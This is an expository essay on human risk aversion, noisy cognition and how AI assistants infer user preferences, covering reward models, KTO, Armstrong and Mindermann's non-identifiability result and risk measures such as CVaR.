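*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above or $1 below the gamble's average payout, equally often, so someone who cared only about the average would choose the sure amount half the time. In the riskless version, the gamble became a certain payment written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30, and participants only had to pick the larger of two sums.

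In one condition of the main experiment, people simply chose, and the results resembled Oprea's. They took the sure amount 76% of the time when the alternative was risky and 64% of the time when it was a riskless formula. In another condition, people first filled in a table of what each option could pay and how likely each payment was. They took the sure amount over the risky option about as often as in the first condition, but over the riskless formula only 55% of the time.

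In 12% of the riskless tasks, people wrote down that at least one option was risky. They took the plain amount in 71% of those tasks, compared with 53% of the rest. Later experiments reminded people that no risk was involved, or copied Oprea's format, in which the experimenter draws either one ticket or all of them.

| Condition | Took the sure amount over a gamble | Took the plain amount over a riskless calculation |
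|---|---|---|
| No aid | 76% | 64% |
| Filled in a table before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format with reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's format, no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

In the last row, people who passed the comprehension questions were slightly more cautious about real gambles than those who made errors, at 81% compared with 75%. This counts against Oprea's further argument that people who fail such questions are inattentive and take shortcuts everywhere, since those who pass should then be less cautious about real gambles as well. Teaching does not seem to have removed the confusion. In the main experiment, people who answered practice questions wrongly and received corrections were still more likely to misread later tasks.

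Bernheim and colleagues conclude that most of the riskless "caution" came from people who thought they were facing risk. They also find that even people who had filled in the table correctly sometimes picked the smaller payment, and tended to avoid an option if it was the only one that needed a calculation. These people may have distrusted their own sums, which would be a real aversion to uncertainty, but about their arithmetic rather than the draw.

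These experiments weaken the case that small-stakes caution is a mistake, but they do not prove that it is a preference. In the experiment that included only the reminder, 82% of people said they calculated in the riskless tasks, but only 48% said they did so for the gambles. People may calculate carefully when the answer is a fixed sum but rely on intuition when it is a gamble, and intuition can lead to different errors. Risk can also make a problem harder to think about. Oprea cites an experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and colleagues in which people overbid for objects of uncertain value, and did so 20 percentage points less often when the value was certain. Some of the gap between the two columns may therefore come from confusion that arises only under risk.

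Other evidence suggests that cautious choices are errors. Oprea's literature review includes studies in which people became less cautious over small stakes, and made the typical choices in Allais's gambles less often, as they gained experience. Two recent papers he cites find that people endorse the axioms of expected utility when they see them stated but violate them when choosing. But he also reports that telling people a lottery's average value has little effect on what they will pay for it, so an assistant that displays the average is unlikely to eliminate its users' caution.

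Asking users how confident they are will not tell a designer whether cautious choices are mistakes. In experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, people who rated their confidence below 50 out of 100 took the sure amount 43% of the time, compared with 78% for the rest. If low confidence were a sign of error, taking the gamble would be the mistake. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 600 people why they had been less than fully confident in their choices between gambles. In half the cases, the top reason was that the option they had chosen was risky. They were unsure how it would turn out, which is different from doubting that they had chosen well.

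Bernheim and colleagues argue that labelling a sound choice as flawed is worse than missing a flawed one, because the label can justify overruling people. On the present evidence, an assistant has good reason to check that users understand the odds and payments, but little reason to override any caution that remains once they do.

### Caution from imprecise numbers

A more exact theory of how people might act cautiously without disliking risk starts from perception. People judge brightness and weight imprecisely, and their judgements lean towards the values they usually encounter. Economists including Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford apply this idea to sums of money.

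1. A person sees a gamble with a chance p of a prize X, and a sure amount C. She registers each amount only roughly. Her mental reading of X is r_X = ln X + noise, and her reading of C is r_C = ln C + noise. The logarithm means that she confuses $10 with $11 about as easily as $100 with $110.
2. She knows from experience what amounts are common. In logarithms, these amounts have an average m and a variance σ². The noise has a variance ν².
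3. Since her reading may be wrong, her best estimate of each amount lies between the reading and m. The reading has a weight of β = σ²/(σ² + ν²), which is 1 if she perceives perfectly and falls as the noise grows.
4. She takes whichever option now seems to pay more on average. The terms in m appear on both sides and cancel, so she takes the gamble if β(r_X − r_C) > ln(1/p).
5. Averaging over the noise, she therefore takes the gamble more than half the time only if

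X/C > (1/p)^(1/β)

Suppose someone wants only to maximise her average winnings and must choose between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger prize. With perfect perception, she gambles if the prize is more than twice the sure amount, which is the risk-neutral rule. If β = 0.75, the prize has to be more than 2^(4/3), or about 2.52, times the sure amount before she gambles more often than not, so she usually takes a sure $10 over an even chance of $24. She is cautious because she shrinks her estimate of the difference between the two amounts towards zero while taking the odds at face value.

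The formula depends only on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, so it implies as much caution for $10 as for $10,000. This avoids Rabin's problem with large stakes. But it also implies that raising all the stakes twentyfold should change nothing, whereas Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious. Noisy perception can therefore explain at most part of their results.

The simple version also fails for long shots. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.75, the prize must be more than 21 times the sure amount before someone chooses the gamble, although ten times would be fair. The model therefore predicts great caution where people usually take risks. One remedy is to assume that people also perceive probabilities imprecisely. They would then perceive a 10% chance as higher than it is and a 90% chance as lower, in each case closer to more familiar odds, which can reproduce the fourfold pattern.

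Oprea counts the paper by Khaw, Li and Woodford among several that directly connect anomalies in lottery choices with the predictions of noisy cognition. He also cites the economists Benjamin Enke and Cassidy Shubatt, who identified the features of a lottery that make its average hard to work out and found that the same features predicted when people's choices would depart from that average. This association fits a noise model well, but it cannot establish how much caution would remain if people could read every gamble perfectly.

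### The cost of thinking

In the noise model, the person does as well as she can with imprecise readings. Resource-rational analysis extends this reasoning to effort. The best way of deciding is then the one that gives the best result after subtracting the effort of thinking.

Suppose someone receives many offers to swap a sure amount for a gamble, and cares only about average winnings. She knows from experience that 40% of the gambles are worth g dollars more than the sure amount and 60% are worth g dollars less. She can refuse them all without thinking. She can glance at each one, which takes effort she values at 20 cents and gives the right answer 80% of the time. Or she can do the full calculation, which is always right but takes effort she values at $1.

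If she refuses every gamble, she gains nothing. If she glances at each one, she gains 0.4 × 0.8 × g on average from the good gambles she accepts and loses 0.6 × 0.2 × g on the bad ones. Subtracting 0.20 for the glance leaves 0.2g − 0.20. If she does the full calculation, she averages 0.4g − 1.

| Difference in value (g) | Refuse all | Glance | Calculate | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0 | −$0.10 | −$0.80 | Refuse all |
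| $2 | $0 | $0.20 | −$0.20 | Glance |
| $20 | $0 | $3.80 | $7.00 | Calculate |

When the differences between the options are small, a person refuses every gamble to save effort, though an observer would call her risk averse. If most of the gambles on offer were good, the same reasoning could lead her to accept them all, and she would look reckless.

Bernheim and colleagues distinguish between mistaken choices and improvable ones. Refusing the small gambles is not a mistake, given what thinking costs her, but it is improvable, because someone with a better way of calculating could do better for her. An AI assistant that works out each gamble for a tenth of a cent could collect nearly all of the 20 cents per offer that she sensibly forgoes when g is $0.50. It would be right to do so only if she cares about the average alone.

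If caution comes from saving effort, it should fade when more is at stake, because people will think harder. Oprea's results are broadly consistent with this. When he ran the experiment on 113 university students with five times the usual payments, the fourfold pattern weakened in both lotteries and mirrors. But he changed the participants and the payments together, so either change could be responsible. Saving effort cannot explain why Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious at higher stakes.

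A theorist who is free to assume how burdensome thinking is can also make almost any choice look optimal. In the example, the observer can't call the person's refusal sensible without knowing what a minute's thought is worth to her. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a given shortcut is the best available or a bad habit.

### Machines cannot calculate everything either

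An AI system calculates far faster than a person, but it cannot maximise expected utility exactly in every problem. Suppose that the outcome of a plan depends on n yes-or-no events, such as whether each of n roads floods, and that each event is independent and has an even chance. The plan has a utility of 1 if the events satisfy some logical condition, and 0 if they do not. Its expected utility is then

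EU = (number of combinations that satisfy the condition) / 2ⁿ

A program that could always compute this number exactly and quickly could also count the solutions of any logical formula. Computer scientists know of no fast method for that and widely believe none exists. Checking every combination is impractical even with 100 roads, which have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. A computer that checked a billion billion of them each second would need about 40,000 years.

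This result concerns the worst case. Many real problems have a structure that makes them easy, as when the expected length of a journey is the sum of the expected lengths of its stages. Where no such structure exists, engineers settle for estimates. A program that simulates 10,000 journeys will usually estimate the probability of a late arrival to within one percentage point. But a disaster with a probability of one in a million per journey will not appear in 99% of runs of this size. If the disaster is bad enough to dominate the expected utility, the estimate will usually omit the outcome that a cautious user cares about most.

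Marwala (2018), in *The limit of artificial intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with a looser argument. He argues that machines work with incomplete data and imperfect models, and that in most practical problems they cannot know whether the best option they have found is the best there is. He concludes that machines can be logical but never fully rational, although they can be more rational than humans. His claim that a wrong model cannot lead to a rational decision is too strong, because a navigation program that overestimates every journey by five minutes will still pick the fastest route.

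Eight years later, in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Marwala writes of Simon's limits on human decisions that "AI breaks those bounds", and that rationality now grows with computing power. This differs from his earlier view partly in emphasis. In 2018 he had already written that technology can push back the limits, and he uses nearly the same name for the idea in both places, flexibly bounded rationality. AI can exceed human limits on memory and speed and still have limits of its own, and more computing power may move those limits very little. Each extra road in the flooding example doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster could check all the combinations for only about ten more roads in the same time.

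## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

An assistant that acts for someone usually has to use her choices to estimate what she wants. The designer assumes a model of how a person turns wants into choices, and the algorithm then finds the utility or reward function that makes the observed choices most likely under that model. When the choices are sequences of actions, such as a driver's manoeuvres, engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning. If the assumed model is wrong, the algorithm still returns a function, which may look sensible.

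### The logit choice rule

The usual model of the chooser in machine learning is the logit choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that a person picks option c as

P(c) = e^(β·U(c)) / Σ e^(β·U(c′))

where U is expected utility, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how consistently she picks the better ones. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options whose utilities differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3.

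For two options the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from pairwise comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is a score for each option, with β absorbed into it. Developers of language models use this formula when people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. They train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers by minimising the average of −log P(preferred over rejected). For a single pair, this penalty is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The learned score then becomes the objective for training the language model, usually with a second penalty for moving too far from the original model.

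Under the logit rule, only the product of β and utility affects the probabilities, so knowing that a person picks the better option 73% of the time doesn't reveal whether she has a weak preference and chooses carefully or a strong preference and chooses carelessly. The rule also mishandles near-duplicates. If a commuter takes the train and the bus equally often, and the company adds a second bus that is identical except for its colour, the rule predicts that she will take the train only a third of the time.

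The rule's main difficulty with risk is that it treats every departure from the best choice as noise. Suppose the user takes a sure $19 over a 90% chance of $25 in eight of ten such choices. If the designer sets utility equal to dollars, the gamble is the better option, and no value of β makes the $19 more likely to be chosen than the gamble. The closest fit is β = 0, which models a consistently cautious person as choosing at random. If the designer instead lets the algorithm fit a curved utility function, the same choices produce a risk-averse one.

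### What a $15 payment reveals

The insurance example from Lee and colleagues shows how a wrong model of a user can lead to harmful decisions. A user pays $15 to remove a 1% chance of losing $1,000. Her assistant's designer assumed that she is risk neutral and knows the probability, so the assistant concludes that losing $1,000 matters to her as much as at least $1,500 ($15 / 0.01). Later it finds that she will certainly lose $1,000 unless it acts, and it is willing to spend up to $1,500 to prevent this. If a certain $1,000 loss matters to her only as much as $1,000, she could end up $500 worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

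Other models explain the same purchase without exaggerating the loss.

| Assumed model of the user | Explanation of the purchase | Most the assistant would pay to prevent a certain $1,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, knows the odds | The loss matters as much as $1,500 or more | $1,500 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) | α is at least about 0.00077 per dollar | $1,000 |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | A 1% chance of loss has a weight of about 4% | $1,000 |
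| Risk neutral, misjudges the odds | She believes the chance is at least 1.5% | $1,000 |

The first explanation in the table could still be right. If losing $1,000 would make the user miss her rent and lose her home, she may well want the assistant to spend $1,500. A designer who considers several explanations can rule some out by observing more varied choices. If she declines to pay $1,200 to prevent a certain loss of $1,000, the first explanation is wrong. If she cancels the insurance after learning the true odds, she had probably misjudged them.

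### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

Varied choices are not enough on their own, however. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which captures what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only her policy, π = p(R), which is what she does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. So even an observer who could predict everything she does could not rule out any reward function.

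An assistant that makes no further assumptions also has no safe option. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Scientists often choose among rival explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour turn out to be very short:

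- She wants nothing and follows fixed habits.
- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she does.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and fails every time.

Any explanation of an insurance buyer's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Some explanations add only a few lines to the description. Reversing both the goal and the planner in an explanation also adds almost no length. If one program explains the buyer as someone who wants to keep her money and acts fairly sensibly, a program of about the same length explains her as someone who wants to lose it and acts perversely.

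Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to record the exact strength of each bias and why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's bids more for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational. In one experiment on Allais's gambles, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The formal results assume a reasonable programming language, since a language could have the sensible explanation built in.

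The same proof applies both to explanations no designer would accept, such as that users want to lose money, and to ones people take seriously, such as that a cautious choice is an error rather than a preference. Even in Oprea's riskless "mirrors", taking $19 instead of a certain $22.50 counts as a mistake only if we assume that people want more money. That assumption is very plausible, but the choices alone do not establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

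### Assumptions about the chooser

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building resource rationality into the learner, which means assuming that people make good use of limited thinking. The learner would then favour explanations based on shortcuts that save effort, and give more weight to choices people make after long deliberation. It would consider it unlikely that someone worked out the best action and then did the opposite, because that saves no effort. They claim only that this approach may avoid the problem of perverse explanations, and a designer still has to estimate how burdensome thinking is for each user.

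A designer can instead assume a specific bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. If an AI system assumes instead that she overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

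If the learner has the right model of a person, a bias can even make her goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever reward she wants, so the learner can't infer her goal from that choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which makes her goal clear.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with rewards and penalties on some squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some overestimated or underestimated the chance of slipping off course, and half of the 12 also acted with some randomness. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned, and they used it to infer the rewards. They then had an ideal planner pursue the inferred goals and measured how much of the maximum reward it earned.

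| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed the logit rule | 79.7% |
| Learned the bias, starting from a model of perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the bias with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias beat both standard assumptions, but the last row shows the result without any assumption that the demonstrator was competent, which is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's work.

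Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning a bias is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate neural network to plan. They base this on the perfect demonstrator, for which an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned network 86.9%. The exact method also did better with the five demonstrators that were biased but not noisy, but it recovered only about 9% with two of the noisy ones. Across all 12 demonstrators it averaged 71.9%, well below the learned network's average. Learning the bias therefore seems safer when a designer does not know how noisy people are. However, all the demonstrators were simulated, and each kept the same bias across thousands of tasks. The most successful method also needed 7,000 examples with known rewards, which would be hard to collect for real people.

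### Predicting a cautious partner

Some systems only need to predict what a person will do. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, studied robots that must anticipate the people around them, such as a self-driving car waiting to turn left while another driver approaches a yellow light. They kept the logit rule but replaced expected reward with each action's value under prospect theory. The robot then predicts that people will favor the option that looks best to them after weighting losses more heavily than gains and distorting probabilities.

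Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and reaching a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a smaller fine for returning the car late. They varied the time limit, the information about the odds and the chance that the light would turn red, which was either 5% or 95%. More people chose to stop than to accelerate in every condition. At 5%, accelerating had the higher expected reward, so the ordinary logit model could not give stopping the higher probability, but the prospect-theory version could. They report that the prospect-theory version predicted drivers' choices more accurately, and that modelling risk matters most when the options have similar expected rewards.

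The prospect-theory model is partly guaranteed to fit the same data more closely, because it has five extra parameters and becomes the ordinary model when they are all set to 1. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it measured how well people and robots worked together. People stacked cups alongside a robot arm that used one of the two models to predict which cup they would reach for. With the prospect-theory model, the arm predicted cautious choices and kept out of the way. Participants finished more efficiently with this version and preferred working with it.

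A car that expects a driver to stop can avoid a collision without knowing whether good sense or a bias makes her stop, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result is not a problem for it. But a robot that takes over her driving needs to know the reason. Kwon and colleagues call the cautious choices suboptimal, but that judgment follows from the rewards they assigned, and some philosophers would call the same choices reasonable.

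### Prospect theory in language model training

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied prospect theory to training language models. Its method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single answers labeled good or bad, such as with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and does not need pairwise comparisons. Companies can collect these labels more cheaply and in larger numbers than comparisons.

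For each answer, the method computes a reward

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It compares r with a reference point z₀, which measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point. The value of the answer is then

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer

v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

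where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training minimises the average of λ − v, using the λ that matches each label, and so makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The curve is steepest at the reference point. With β = 1, a small change in r has about 14 times as much effect there as it does 4 units away, so training concentrates on answers that are still near the reference point.

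In experiments, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization matched or exceeded Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairwise comparisons, for models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This held even when it trained on comparisons split into separate good and bad answers, without information about which answers had been paired. It also matched DPO while using up to 90% fewer good examples.

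Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that such methods succeed partly because their loss functions reflect human biases, including loss aversion. To test this, they compared two methods whose losses have the required form with two whose losses do not. The first pair did at least as well at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. Because the four methods also differ in many other ways, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of resembling human psychology.

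The success of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization is very weak evidence about human attitudes to risk. Nobody chooses between gambles during training. The "gains" and "losses" are changes in the log-probability of a text, and the people labelling the answers never see these changes. Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped probability weighting because people do not see a language model's full range of possible answers. They replaced prospect theory's power function with the S-shaped curve because the power function made training numerically unstable. They also replaced the loss-aversion parameter with two weights, λ_D and λ_U, which developers can set freely, and setting them equal removes loss aversion. A simpler explanation for the results is that a loss function with this shape works well on messy labels, whatever inspired it.

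Other researchers have since used the method for practical reasons that don't depend on whether people are loss averse. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extended it to image generators and said it was resilient to noisy feedback. *MR-Align* (2025) built on it to make reasoning models more factually accurate, noting that it handles unequal numbers of good and bad labels well. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves say that no single loss of this kind is best in every setting.

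### Asking people directly

A designer who wants to know a particular user's attitude to risk can ask her. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare several ways of doing this. Price lists, such as Holt and Laury's ten choices, are systematic, but they require concentration, and the order and range of the rows can influence the answers. Single choices between pairs of lotteries are easier to understand, but the designer needs a statistical model to estimate the user's attitude from them.

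Inferring people's risk aversion from their choices is unreliable. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Holt and Laury that found little evidence that people who are cautious in one task are cautious in another. People seem much more risk averse when they sell lotteries than when they buy them, and their attitudes also seem to change when they name a price instead of choosing between two options. An assistant that asks its user about imaginary gambles would probably also underestimate the user's caution over large real sums, as hypothetical choices did in Holt and Laury's experiments.

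Simple questions about risk in general are better at revealing people's attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey in which the economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in their lives. The answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall attitude. Reports of traffic offences, smoking and choice of occupation were also informative, and the survey measures predicted risk-taking in experiments with real payoffs. A single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation in individual attitudes, but much still depends on the setting.

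This evidence partly conflicts with Holt and Laury's review, which found little sign that choices in experimental tasks explain the risks people say they take in life. Both findings could be true, since a relationship can be clear across thousands of people and still be too weak to predict what any one of them will do. Answers to general questions about risk are also imprecise. Someone who rates her willingness to take risks at 3 out of 10 is probably cautious, but her rating isn't enough to predict whether she would pay $15 or $40 for the insurance.

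| Method | Reliability | Prediction of real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | Low across tasks, sensitive to layout | Weak when the stakes are hypothetical |
| Lottery pairs | Low across tasks, needs a statistical model | Weak when the stakes are hypothetical |
| General self-report | Fairly good | Some success, but imprecise for one person |
| Reports of past episodes | Affected by memory and self-image | Depends on how accurate the memories are |
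| Observed behaviour | Good if the records are full | Best when the new choices are of the same kind |

Clatterbuck and colleagues favour observed behaviour and general self-reports over choices between lotteries. Records from a trading app, for example, capture the same kind of decision that an investment assistant will make. But they may not show which alternatives the user considered, so the assistant may infer a preference about an option she never noticed. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking her after a trade how satisfied she was with it. This helps to separate preferences from mistakes, although satisfaction can depend on how the trade happened to turn out. A reasonable approach is to start from a general self-report and adjust it using real choices in the area where the assistant will work.

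### When there is no single utility function to find

All these methods assume that people have settled preferences to measure. But a person may have no ranking between two options, or form one only when asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. If so, someone who gives one answer to a price list and another to a direct choice may have constructed a different preference each time, rather than misreporting one fixed value.

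Most training data don't show when a person is unable to compare two options, because people judging two answers from a language model usually have to pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a system learning her preferences. She may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the system treats the reversal as an error.

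The logit rule treats being unable to compare two options as valuing them equally. If a person picks each of two jobs half the time, the rule gives the jobs equal utility, whatever the value of β, the parameter for how reliably she picks the option with higher utility. Someone who valued the jobs equally would take either one if it paid $500 more. But someone who cannot compare an interesting job with a secure one may stay just as undecided after the raise. The rule can fit her choices only by lowering β or by assigning little utility to the extra $500, even though she may be choosing carefully and care about the money.

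Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations that leave room for such gaps, including utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the insurance buyer pays $15 to remove the 1% risk but would refuse to pay $25. If she has constant absolute risk aversion, her α lies between about 0.0008 and 0.0017. For any α in that range, insurance against a 5% chance of losing $1,000 would be worth $70 to her but not $120. For prices between about $73 and $116, the answer depends on α, so the assistant has to ask her.

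Her answer will narrow the range if she has a definite attitude that the assistant has not yet learned. If she has no settled view between those prices, she may agree to pay $90 today and refuse next week. An assistant that treated today's answer as her true α would then be acting on a more precise preference than she has. Defenders of a single utility function can reply that the common factor in Dohmen's survey shows that people have fairly stable attitudes to risk. But a person can be consistently cautious without having an exact price for any particular risk, which an algorithm that maximises expected utility needs.

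## Objectives that give extra weight to bad outcomes

A designer who wants a cautious system has to build caution into its objective. One way is to replace the average loss with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight.

Suppose a navigation program has to choose between two routes. Route S always takes 30 minutes. Route R takes 25 minutes nine times in ten, but 60 minutes when there is a traffic jam. R averages 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 60 = 28.5 minutes, so a program that minimises expected travel time chooses R. S takes 1.5 minutes longer on average but avoids the risk of the jam. Whether a risk-averse program chooses S depends on its risk measure and the measure's settings.

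### Four risk measures

Mean-variance adds a penalty for spread to the average:

E[X] + c · Var(X)

Here X is the travel time, Var(X) is its average squared distance from the mean, and c sets the size of the penalty. R has a variance of 0.9 × 3.5² + 0.1 × 31.5² = 110.25. With c = 0.1 it scores 39.5, while S has no spread and scores 30. This objective suits a person who dislikes unpredictability, but it also penalises unusually short trips. A route that takes 30 minutes nine times in ten and 10 minutes otherwise is never slower than S, yet its variance of 36 gives it a score of 31.6, so the program would reject it. Mean-variance therefore fails one of the conditions for a coherent risk measure, which is that an option that is never worse cannot get a worse score. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the measures that are not coherent.

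The entropic measure is the counterpart of constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

(1/α) · ln E[e^(αX)]

For a person with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over minutes, ln(E[e^(αX)])/α is the certainty equivalent of a trip that takes X minutes. With α = 0.05 per minute, e^(αX) is 3.49 for a 25-minute trip and 20.09 for a 60-minute trip. The average for R is 0.9 × 3.49 + 0.1 × 20.09 = 5.15, and ln(5.15)/0.05 is about 32.8 minutes, so S is the better choice by this measure. Each extra minute counts for more than the one before, so the jams contribute 39% of the 5.15 even though they are a tenth of the trips. *Tilted empirical risk minimization* (Li, 2021) describes using this formula as a training loss. When the parameter is zero, the formula gives the average loss, and as the parameter grows, it approaches the single worst loss.

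Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction q of cases, for a chosen q. When q is a tenth, R's worst cases are all jams, so its CVaR is 60 minutes, compared with 30 for S. When q is a fifth, half of R's worst cases are jams and half are ordinary trips, so its CVaR is 42.5 minutes. CVaR equals the mean when q is 1 and approaches the worst case as q shrinks to zero (*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025). It suits someone who wants her bad days to be tolerable and does not mind how good the others are.

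A measure derived from prospect theory keeps the travel times but changes their weights. Under the 1992 weighting function for losses, a 10% chance has a weight of about 17%, so R scores 0.17 × 60 + 0.83 × 25, or about 31 minutes. This calculation models a person who overweights small chances, but it omits the reference point and loss aversion. If the traveller expects a 30-minute trip and judges other times as gains or losses relative to that, the full 1992 formula gives R a value of about −4.7 and S a value of zero. Without loss aversion, R's value would be only −0.5.

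| Measure | Route S | Route R | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 | 28.5 | Only the average matters |
| Mean plus 0.1 × variance | 30 | 39.5 | Any unpredictability is bad |
| Entropic, α = 0.05 | 30 | 32.8 | Each extra minute hurts more than the last |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 30 | 60 | Only the bad days matter |
| Prospect-theory weights | 30 | 31.0 | Small chances loom large |

### How training minimises CVaR

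To average the worst tenth of cases, an algorithm has to know which cases belong to it, and these change every time training adjusts the system. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids the problem:

CVaR_q(X) = min over t of { t + (1/q) · E[max(X − t, 0)] }

The number t is a trial threshold for the worst cases. For the worst fifth of trips on R, the expression in braces is 62.5 at t = 20, 42.5 at t = 25, 50 at t = 40 and 60 at t = 60. The minimum, 42.5, matches the direct calculation.

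For any fixed t the formula contains only an ordinary average, which engineers can estimate from a batch of examples. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a study of algorithms that protect investors against losses, trains a benchmark agent this way. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the system on a batch of cases and record each loss.
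2. Subtract t from each loss, and replace negative results with zero.
3. Average the results, divide by q and add t.
4. Adjust both the system and t to make the total smaller.

Cases below the threshold become zeros in step 2, so the system learns nothing from them. If q is 0.05, it learns from only about five cases in a batch of 100, so it needs about 20 times as many cases as it would if it learned from all of them. The problem is worse when disasters are rare. If a jam has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each trip, about 90% of batches of 100 trips contain no jam. In those batches, the algorithm learns only from the slowest ordinary trips.

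### A measure modelled on human judgement

Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019), in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, asked whether a model trained with prospect-theory weights would have properties people want besides a low average loss. Their objective is

E[ℓ · w′(F(ℓ))]

where ℓ is the loss on one case, F(ℓ) is the share of cases with a loss no larger than ℓ, and w′ is the slope of a weighting curve. They used a cubic curve with settings chosen to resemble the 1992 estimates. With those settings, the largest and smallest losses have a weight of 2.4 and the median loss has a weight of 0.3. During training, the algorithm ranks the losses in a batch, multiplies each by its weight and adjusts the model. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar call this a heuristic, since they have no proof that it finds the best model.

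One of the three tasks used to test the human-aligned objective was an artificial prediction problem in which 5% of the cases followed a different rule from the rest. The objective gave a lower error on this minority than ordinary training did. CVaR over a small fraction of the worst cases lowered the error on the minority further but raised it on the majority.

The second task used COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. For each of seven attributes, Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar split the defendants into two groups and recorded the higher error rate of the two. The human-aligned model made more errors than the ordinary one, but these higher error rates varied less across attributes.

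In the third task, a neural network labelled faces from the UTKFace dataset as male or female. The paper compared results for white people with those for everyone else, and added a standard method that reweights the training data to make it fairer.

| Result, averaged over 10 runs | Ordinary training | Reweighted data | Human-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.67% | 87.67% | 87.51% |
| Gap in the share labelled female | 8.8 points | 8.8 points | 8.3 points |
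| Gap in the share of women recognised | 5.0 points | 5.2 points | 4.4 points |

The human-aligned network was 0.16 percentage points less accurate than the ordinarily trained one, and it narrowed both gaps by about half a point. But the gaps had a standard deviation of more than two points across runs, so the improvement could be due to chance. The human-aligned network also did slightly worse on the Theil index, another fairness measure.

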